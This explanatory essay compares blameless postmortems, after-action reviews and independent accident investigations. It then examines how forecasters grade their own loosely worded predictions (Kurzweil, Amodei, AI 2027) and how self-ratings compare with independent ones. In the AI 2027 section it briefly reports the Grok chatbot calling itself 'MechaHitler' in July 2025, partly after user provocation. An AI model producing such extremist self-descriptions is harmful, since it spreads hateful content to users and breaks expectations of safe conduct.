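Software companies, armies and accident investigators have each developed a routine for reviewing what happened. All three routines aim to find causes rather than punish people, but they differ in who judges.

At Google, engineers write a "blameless" postmortem after any significant failure of a service. Google's *Postmortem Culture* and its template, Google's *Example Postmortem*, set out the procedure:

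1. Before anything goes wrong, teams agree which events will require a postmortem, such as loss of data, downtime beyond a set limit, or a fault that the monitoring system missed.
2. After an incident, the people involved build a timeline, minute by minute, and link it to logs and messages.
3. They describe the impact, the trigger and the underlying causes, and list what went well, what went wrong and where they got lucky.
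4. They choose fixes and give each one an owner.
5. Senior engineers check whether the data are complete, the causes go deep enough and the fixes have the right priority. The team then shares the document widely and files it.

The agreed triggers make it harder to skip an embarrassing case. The timeline limits hindsight by showing what people knew at each moment. The heading for luck counters outcome bias by recording how the same decisions could have ended worse. Google's template describes an invented outage in which a search engine for Shakespeare's works collapsed after a new sonnet was discovered. The engineers needed the sonnet's text to make the repair, and a mailing list happened to have it.

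To limit blame, engineers write postmortems on the assumption that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had". Google compares a bad and a good postmortem of a real incident, in which an engineer retried a failed step while retiring some servers. The list of machines to erase was now empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of that type in the world. The bad postmortem, which Google wrote as a deliberate example, blames the incident on one engineer's careless ignorance and proposes making people less error-prone. The good one concentrates on the software, with fixes such as preventing any single command from affecting so many machines. Google reports that when a similar incident happened three years later, the earlier fixes greatly reduced the damage, so the postmortem seems to have helped without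 removing the underlying problem.

Armies use a shorter and more conversational routine, the after-action review. Soldiers meet soon after an exercise or operation, usually with a facilitator, and work through four questions. *How to Run an After Action Review for Business*, by Afterburner, a company that sells such training, lists them: what did the team plan, what happened, why, and what should it do differently? Starting with the plan helps because people state their intentions before explaining the result. Teams also hold these reviews after successes, so they can catch bad decisions that turned out well. Hospitals have adopted the method. In *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises leaders to reinforce what went well and to avoid blaming any individual for what did not. The weakness is that participants judge their own work, and some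 of them outrank the others.

In an independent accident investigation, outsiders judge what went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is separate from both the airlines and their regulator. Its investigators secure the wreckage and flight recorders, interview witnesses and assemble a public file of facts. The airline and the manufacturer can contribute experts to the fact-finding but take no part in the board's analysis. The board's members then vote on the probable cause and issue recommendations, which they cannot enforce. To limit blame, US law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

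Flight recorders greatly reduce investigators' reliance on memory, but investigators can still underestimate how confusing a situation was. The board addressed this after birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet in 2009 and the pilot landed it on the Hudson River. In simulators, pilots who turned back immediately often reached an airport, but they knew what was about to happen. To test more fairly what the crew could have done, investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding how to respond. With that delay, the attempt to return ended in a crash.

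### Measured effects

The best quantitative evidence is on debriefs, short reviews such as the after-action review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved later performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, a good result for sessions that lasted about 18 minutes.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match percentile gains on a bell curve, which suggests that the average person or team with a debrief would outperform about 75% of those without one, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. The figure does not mean that those with debriefs got 25% more done.

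The evidence is a weak guide to how well an organisation reviews a serious failure. Forty of the 46 samples involved simulated tasks, which people can repeat under similar conditions. The effect was 0.58 where researchers measured performance objectively and 1.07 where someone rated it, so ratings overstate the benefit. Many of the studies did not assign people at random. There is also little research on whether the gains last, according to the experiment *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*.

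The meta-analysis also cannot show whether blamelessness helps. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefs meant for learning, not punishment, so they had no punitive ones for comparison. They do cite research on staff appraisals in which people who expected punishment became more defensive and shared less information, which indirectly supports Google's reasoning. Google says it is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it publishes no figures with the claim.

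Facilitators may make debriefs much more effective. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect size of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two samples lacked a facilitator.

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. After a serious error, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, a structured search for the underlying problems that made the error likely. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that the main US accreditation body for hospitals has required these analyses since 1995, and that researchers have not rigorously studied whether they work.

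Investigators often look for system failures but then recommend changes in staff behavior. Kellogg, Hettinger, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 root cause analyses and judged many of the proposed solutions weak. The solutions often involved staff training and rarely redesigned the process. A later literature review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reached a similar conclusion and found no agreed way to judge whether a recommendation had worked. The effect of a reminder probably fades sooner than that of a redesigned machine, but "weak" describes only the type of remedy, and these reviews did not measure how many patients were harmed afterwards.

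The method may be part of the problem. Peerally and colleagues (2016) argue that the term "root cause" encourages investigators to look for a single cause, and that timelines and the "five whys" (asking why repeatedly until a basic cause emerges) lead them to favour a simple story over a wider view of the system. A timeline is also one of the best defences against hindsight in any postmortem, because it records the order of events and what people knew at the time, but it can make one chain of events look like the whole explanation.

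A promise not to blame anyone can also fail in practice. AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* describes a patient who lost a newly transplanted kidney after an error with an anticoagulant. The surgeon complained furiously about the "incompetence" of others. The hospital's safety officer tried to run the investigation without passing judgment, but had great difficulty keeping it on track.

### Whether blamelessness protects managers

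Blameless postmortems may mainly benefit the people with the most power. Managers decide how many staff a team has, how tight its deadlines are and which repairs can wait. In a blameless postmortem, they avoid blame along with the engineer who typed the wrong command, although they had more choice than the engineer. They may also control the review. Hospital managers sometimes conduct the root cause analysis themselves, as in the case study *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*.

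Google's advice on language partly supports this objection. In one example, an engineer misses a training session and later prolongs an outage. A colleague asks the engineer's manager why the manager is not making sure everyone finishes the training. Google considers this too accusatory and suggests saying instead that the training could be compulsory, or that staff could get a reminder to ask for help sooner. The new wording is more likely to produce a fix, but the manager no longer has to explain anything.

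In another example, a vice-president says that someone must have known beforehand that a change was a bad idea, and demands to know why nobody listened. Google recommends asking instead whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. This is better because it doesn't assume that somebody knew, and it allows the answer to be a management decision.

Defenders of blameless reviews can reply that blame tends to fall on junior staff. Hospital investigators proposed retraining individuals even though their method was meant to examine the system, and a more punitive process would probably make that worse. Junior staff are also the ones who know about the impossible deadline or the postponed repair, and they are less likely to mention it if they fear punishment. Google's procedure does allow criticism of management. When incidents recur, teams are supposed to ask whether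 work on new features is taking priority over repairs, and every fix must have a named owner.

The reply is right about candour, but naming someone to carry out a repair does not hold anyone responsible for the decision that made it necessary. Air crash investigators can leave blame aside because regulators and courts can pursue it separately, with their own evidence. A company that reviews itself often has no separate process for this, and its senior managers may decide what the published version includes. Assuming that everyone acted well on the information they had helps get people to talk, but a review cannot treat that assumption as a finding, because some people do ignore what they know.

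A blameless postmortem can still describe managers' decisions as causes, with dates and reasons, and leave discipline to someone else. If an account of a rushed release lists a software bug and a confused operator but not who set the deadline or what they knew at the time, it probably protects those people.

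## Grading one's own predictions when the wording is loose

A reviewer who has the original forecast still has to decide whether events matched it. This is quick if the forecaster stated an event, a date and a probability, but most predictions about technology combine several claims and depend on vague words such as "common" and "most". The grader then has many choices to make, and forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result.

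The best-documented case is that of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in detail. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of these predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October he published a fuller review of the same book, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), which counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, which put 86% in the top two grades.

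### One passage, several scores

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his book and, less than a year later, 147. Volunteers who later tested the book worked from a list of 172. No count is the right one, because a sentence with two verbs and three examples can be counted as one prediction or several.

One passage in the book describes personal computers in 2009. It contains at least five claims, which a strict grader and Kurzweil would mark very differently.

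| Claim about 2009 | Strict grader | Kurzweil's case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes | True | Phones and music players are computers too |
| They are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | False | People carry them in pockets and wear iPods on their sleeves |
| Those with sharp displays range from the size of a ring to that of a thin book | Half true | An iPod nano is not much larger than a credit card |
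| People typically have at least a dozen computers on or around them | False | A desk and a pocket hold close to a dozen, and one chip can contain several |
| A "body LAN" (a local network) connects these computers | False | Bluetooth and Wi-Fi link them |

If the whole passage counts as one prediction, a strict grader has to mark it false, for a score of 0 out of 1. If it counts as five predictions, the strict score is 1 out of 5 (20%), or 1.5 out of 5 (30%) with half credit for the displays. Kurzweil divided the passage into three, graded one part correct and the other two essentially correct, and so scored 3 out of 3. Splitting the passage adds at most 30 percentage points to the strict score, and Kurzweil's reading of the words accounts for the rest of the difference.

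Splitting passages into separate claims can have a larger effect over a whole book. Suppose every passage contains five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. A grader who scores each claim separately will report a success rate of about 80%, while one who requires all five to come true will report about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The difference shrinks when the claims tend to succeed or fail together, but splitting them then counts one success or mistake five times.

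Splitting a prediction into parts also gives credit for parts that were easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer who graded these as two predictions marked the first false and the second true, though few people in 1999 would have doubted the second. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the volunteer questioned whether the second deserved its own point.

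Graders disagree about how to score loosely worded predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions at random and judged five of them true to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten put the success rate at 10% to 20%, mainly because the reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right.

A forecaster's score also depends on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades the previous batch. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report gives its record as 48% on full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. Full credit would have made it 67%. Publishing a justification for each verdict, as the report does, matters more than which rule it prefers, because readers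 can then apply their own.

### What "common" and "essentially correct" can cover

Several of Kurzweil's verdicts depend on giving a word its weakest meaning. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits vertically, would be in common use. He graded this correct because makers of image sensors and some other components used them. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, replied that such chips were a niche product. He cited a 2008 market survey that projected that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

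Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would "commonly" use telephone translation by 2009. He later conceded that nobody could buy the software in June 2009, but pointed out that phone apps were on sale by the end of that year. He also argued that "commonly" did not mean everywhere. The same argument could defend such a prediction about almost any product that exists. If "commonly" only means that some people use the product, the prediction was much less bold than it sounded at the time.

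A forecaster can also broaden the meaning of a noun. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he graded this correct by counting cameras, music players and game consoles as portable computers. His text gave this reading some support, since it referred to devices that make phone calls and give directions. But a reader in 1999 would probably have pictured a laptop without a keyboard.

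Judges with no stake in the result also struggle with loose wording. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology forecasts in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how a later researcher had eight experts rate each forecast independently. On average, they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, but they differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. They agreed most on plain statements, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

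Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. These grades were themselves forecasts, and they accounted for 12 of the 127 successes in his longer list.

### Two groups of volunteers

In 2013 Armstrong published the results of a test in which people other than Kurzweil graded Kurzweil's 2009 predictions. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they wished on a five-point scale from "true" to "false".

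Some of the grading rules in *Assessing Kurzweil* favoured Kurzweil. Volunteers were to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, two years late, and to give obvious predictions full marks. Under the stricter rules, they were to interpret words such as "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, which Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, break down as follows:

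| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

In the first group, 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, so Armstrong and his colleagues consider that result less rigorous.

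A success rate of 42% may be good for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive, though they admit that it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious the predictions were. They are much less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of himself. A forecaster who scores 42% but believes he scored 86% will see little reason to change his methods. The same is true of people who remember their forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgment.

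### Whether the volunteers were unfair

Readers of Armstrong's results objected that the volunteers may have misunderstood what Kurzweil meant, and that a misread prediction will usually look false. They also argued that the volunteers were bound to be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself, and that they may have known too little about recent technology. The last objection has some merit, because the reader who graded the ten sample predictions was about to mark one false, then learned from a link that the systems it described existed.

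If these objections turned every "cannot decide" and "weakly false" verdict into "true", the success rate in the volunteers' assessment would rise to 68%. To reach Kurzweil's 86%, nearly three in five of the "false" verdicts would also have to be wrong. The comparison is inexact because the two lists divide the book differently. But generous grading of borderline cases cannot close the gap alone, and the two extra years had already covered most of the predictions Kurzweil called essentially correct.

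Kurzweil may also have thought that new technologies were more widespread than they were. One reader proposed a good test of both explanations, which is to show the graders Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and see how many verdicts change. If many did, the graders' not knowing that evidence would explain much of the gap between his grades and theirs, and if few did, the disagreement would mostly be about wording.

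Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book. 34 volunteers graded 105 statements. About half of their assessments were "false" and another 15% "weakly false", while about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Several of these concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

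The exact date affected some verdicts. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Both were false in 2019 but arguably true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a grader who allowed one extra year would have given Kurzweil undeserved credit for technological foresight.

### When an excuse is legitimate

Kurzweil's replies resemble those Philip Tetlock heard from political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts, waited for the results and asked the experts to explain them. Those who had been wrong seldom concluded that their theories were at fault. They relied on a few defences, each of which is sometimes correct.

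Some experts defended failed forecasts by saying they were almost right. Those who had thought in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would keep power were especially likely to believe that the attempted coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. This defence is reasonable when there is a measure of closeness that the forecaster did not choose. For example, Quebec voted by only 50.6% to 49.4% to stay in Canada in 1995. Someone who had predicted a vote to leave was wrong about the result but had a fairly accurate picture of the electorate. Without such a measure, forecasters can usually imagine a small change that would have made the forecast come true.

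Another defence was that the forecast was right but early. Whether being early matters depends on what the forecast was for. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was building one due to start work in 2012. A delay of three years is a strong reply to critics who thought he was off by decades, but a weak one to an investor who relied on the date. Kurzweil himself writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. The defence also needs a new deadline, because without one the forecast can never be shown to be wrong. Some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested that his predictions run ten years early, which would make his predictions for 2019 come true by 2029. Others have suggested that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move the date to 2039.

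Experts also defended missed forecasts by arguing that conditions had changed. This defense is legitimate if they stated the condition beforehand and it clearly was not met. For example, if a forecaster predicts that unemployment will fall if the central bank cuts rates, and the bank raises them instead, a reviewer should leave the forecast out of the count, whether or not unemployment falls. A condition that the forecaster mentions only after the miss should not excuse it, because forecasts about large events nearly always depend on something that later changed.

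Some experts told Tetlock that they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a threat than to underestimate it. That may justify the precaution they recommended, but it does not make their probability estimate accurate. Others said that an unlikely event had happened. A single forecast is not enough to test that defence, but a long record can test it, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

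Tetlock found that experts often said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but rarely said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded. To correct for this, a reviewer who forgives near misses should also mark down narrow successes.

### Whether AI came to write 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The first statement has a number and a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. The second contains "may", so almost nothing could prove it wrong.

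Amodei was among the first to grade his own prediction. In October 2025 he discussed it with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and news reports said he had claimed that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. In the essay *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research accepted this as a reasonable summary of Amodei's remarks. Greenblatt adopted what he considered a charitable reading, that the prediction concerned Anthropic itself, and still concluded that it was not true.

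Others applied the 90% prediction to all code. When The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F. It cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but these figures are so far below 90% that their precision hardly matters. One developer thought 90% might be plausible for the parts of websites and apps that users see.

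People also disagreed about what to count. Lines of code are the obvious unit, but a short program can produce millions of useless lines. Some readers argued that Amodei had been talking about jobs and must have meant economically useful code. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes code of little value very easy to produce.

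Anthropic later published better data. According to its *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures make it doubtful that Claude was already writing 90% of merged code in the autumn of 2025, and they cover only the company that makes Claude. But anyone who dismissed Amodei's prediction as absurd in March 2025 was probably further from the truth about Anthropic than he was.

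On the fairest grading, the prediction failed by its deadline on the broad reading and probably failed on the narrow one, but it was right about the direction and much of the scale of the change at Anthropic. "Right but early" is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to know where programming is heading, but it is less useful to a programmer who was deciding in 2025 whether to retrain. Amodei could have prevented most of the argument with one more sentence, such as "By 30 September, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic and at two other large software companies."

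### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes, a few months at a time, how AI could go from today's assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that reality moved half as fast.

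A group of forecasters who graded fifteen of their own predictions about AI concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depended on how they grouped the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. When the forecasters weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. When they averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, the results fell to between 58% and 66%. They published both sets of results but preferred the second method because they consider computing power less central to the pace of AI progress.

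The choice of how to average the fifteen numbers affects their forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the authors calculate that this period moves to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, the same arithmetic gives roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the period ends about a year earlier.

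The choice of baseline mattered too. METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. On this measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. They reported both figures. They had also predicted that the top score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the way. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted.

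AI sped up research much less than predicted in the scenario. One author explained in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that they had overestimated this effect at the start of 2025, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They estimated that the effect in late 2025 was about as large as they had thought it was early in the year. This explanation is convincing, since the experiment came out after the scenario. It also shows that a forecaster can get the growth roughly right and the level wrong, or the reverse, and that a grader has to decide which to score.

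The authors had more latitude in grading their verbal predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. They had predicted that AI models in use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except when users prompted them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors said it was unclear how far this counted, because users had provoked some of the behaviour. They also noted that one passage had been easy to predict because it was already true when they published it. They had predicted that one company would lead the others by three to nine months, and now estimated the lead at up to two months. A reader commenting on the post objected to their verdict on this prediction, asking how they could grade it without saying which company was ahead.

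Outsiders were, if anything, more lenient than the *AI 2027* forecasters were with themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027*, which checked the predictions for mid-2025, found them "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind the scenario. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, wrote a year after publication that many specific predictions now seemed close to reality. Self-graders are therefore not always more lenient than outsiders. The *AI 2027* forecasters had committed themselves to numbers and used the grades to revise their forecasts, which gave them a reason to grade accurately.

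Their later revisions show how soon a grade can go out of date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier, in Kokotajlo's case from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) used a METR estimate to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. They published that probability and listed possible reasons for the error.

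The two verdicts, 65% of the predicted pace and five months ahead, conflict less than they seem to because they cover different things. The earlier one averaged many measures for 2025. The later one concerns a single quantity in late 2026 that nobody can observe directly, and METR's range for the total speed-up, from all causes, was 1.3 to 3. A critic and a supporter of the scenario could each quote one figure accurately and leave readers with opposite impressions.

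### A tournament with questions fixed in advance

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble if someone else writes the questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave numerical forecasts on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate. Many of the questions would have answers within a few years. The institute set the questions and the rules for resolving them before it knew the outcomes, and it scored the forecasts itself.

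*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. One question was when an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, and the contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. The forecasters could not say that they had meant a different kind of gold medal, or that their prediction was essentially correct.

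Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 also recorded numerical predictions in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the survey with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Respondents overestimated AI's score on the bug-fixing test at the end of the year, predicting 88% when it was 81%, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. If they had predicted only "rapid progress", they could have counted both results as successes.

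Even when questions have fixed wording, a forecaster's record on them does not settle whether their larger claims are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk of catastrophe. The superforecasters' poor result on the Olympiad question therefore does not show that they were wrong to rate the danger from AI lower than the experts did.

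## Self-ratings compared with independent ratings of the same work

Kurzweil and the volunteers graded different lists of predictions. Self-ratings are easier to check when someone else rates the same work on the same scale or measures it directly.

### Rating too high and ranking wrongly

Self-ratings can be wrong because people rate all their work too high, or because they misjudge which of it is good and which is bad. Suppose an organisation runs five projects and an outside reviewer scores them out of 100. The last two columns show two sets of scores the organisation might have given itself.

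| Project | Reviewer's score | Self-rating, too high throughout | Self-rating, wrongly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 95 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Correlation with reviewer | | 1 | 0 |

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If the organisation rates everything 15 points too high, anyone who knows this can subtract 15 to recover the reviewer's scores. No similar adjustment can fix the wrongly ranked scores, because their average is already right but the organisation has rated its worst project highest.

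Many studies report only the average gap between self-ratings and independent ratings or only the correlation between them. Both are needed to tell whether people rate themselves too high and whether they rank the work in the same order as independent raters do.

### World Bank projects

The World Bank, which lends to governments for projects such as roads and schools, has compared self-ratings with independent ratings for decades. When a project closes, the staff responsible write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale from "highly unsatisfactory" to "highly satisfactory". The rating combines how relevant the project's objectives were, how far the project achieved them and how efficiently it did so.

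The Independent Evaluation Group, a unit of the bank that reports to its board, not its management, then checks each of these reports. Its evaluators review the evidence at their desks, interview the project's last team leader and assign their own rating. They completed 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year. They study some projects in more depth and can then change the rating again.

Project teams' ratings differed from the independent ratings for 18% of projects that closed in the 2019 financial year and 15% of those that closed in 2020, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021*. These figures include upgrades as well as downgrades, so the share downgraded was no higher than this in either year. The three-point fall equals about six of the 194 projects reviewed for 2020, and the evaluators called it very small. If every difference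 in 2020 had been a downgrade of one step, the teams would have overrated their projects by only 0.15 steps on average.

*World Bank monitoring weak* (2008), by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that follows the bank, reported that the evaluators had found significant differences between self-ratings and independent ratings, and had warned that over-optimism could stop the bank from identifying and fixing failing projects quickly.

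Poor evidence explains part of the gap, because a team with little data on what its project achieved has to rely more on its impressions. The evaluators downgraded projects less often when the completion report was of high quality, and in 2008 they complained that weak monitoring undermined the bank's own evaluations. The share of projects with at least "substantial" monitoring quality has since risen, from 29% in 2013 to 64% in 2023, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024*.

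Incentives probably matter too. *Behind the Mirror*, a review of the bank's self-evaluation systems, found that they mainly served to report results and hold staff accountable. Hardly anyone outside the evaluation group regularly searched the reports for lessons. Staff have little reason to dwell on failures in a report if they expect their superiors to judge them by it and do not expect colleagues to learn from it.

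Teams and evaluators agree on about five projects in six, but their agreement is limited evidence that the ratings are accurate. A desk review depends heavily on what the team wrote, so the evaluator can catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support but may miss evidence the team never collected. The evaluators also found that the bank sometimes approves targets that do not measure development well. If a project aims to train 500 officials and does so, the team and the evaluator can agree that it succeeded even if the officials work no better than before. Between 2013 and 2023, the share of projects that the evaluators rated at least "moderately satisfactory" rose from 68% to 84%. Better projects, better paperwork and easier targets could each have contributed.

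The share of projects rated satisfactory in a given year also depends on when evaluators count the ratings. In the 2021 report, 88% of projects that closed in 2020 were at least moderately satisfactory, up from 79% the year before. The evaluators called the increase extraordinary and said it still needed confirmation. By the 2024 report, the number of rated projects for 2020 had grown from 194 to 248, and the share had fallen to just over 83%. If the earlier ratings did not change, only about two thirds of the projects added later were moderately satisfactory or better. The evaluators had already noticed that reports on successful projects tend to be finished sooner. An organisation that reviews its record before the slower reports arrive will therefore overestimate its performance, even if every rating is fair.

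### Doctors and self-rated ability

Doctors are often expected to identify the gaps in their own knowledge and choose their further training accordingly. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with an external measure, such as an examination or an observer's rating. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 found a weak relationship, no relationship or an inverse one, and 7 found a positive one. In several studies, the doctors who assessed themselves least accurately were those with the weakest skills or the most confidence.

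Chance explains part of that last pattern. Some of the doctors with the lowest marks were unlucky, so their own view of their ability may be more accurate than their mark. Doctors at the bottom of the scale also have more room to overrate than to underrate themselves. Weak doctors may still have less insight into their own ability than strong ones, but the raw comparison exaggerates the difference.

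People in general do only slightly better. *Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability* (Mabe and West, 1982) pooled 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses on subjects from schoolwork to sport and found the same average. If both ratings and ability follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 means that when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher self-rating is more able about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

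These correlations may understate how well people know themselves. Test scores and supervisors' ratings contain random error, which lowers the correlations. People also use rating scales differently. An expert who rates harshly and a beginner who rates generously might both give themselves 7 out of 10, even though each knows which of their own skills is weakest. Studies that compare one person with another do not measure this knowledge of one's own relative strengths and weaknesses. Someone who relies on a lab's review of itself mostly needs the lab to have this knowledge, so that it can tell its less reliable judgments from its more reliable ones.

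### A randomised trial of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that compared what software developers believed about their own speed with how long their work took. The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

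The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They logged their hours and usually recorded their screens. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed.

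Developers with AI may write longer code or divide their work into more pieces, which makes them look more productive if researchers count lines or pieces. Settling the tasks before the coin toss prevented this common problem in the trial, because each task stayed the same whichever way the coin fell.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. The last column applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

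| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 |

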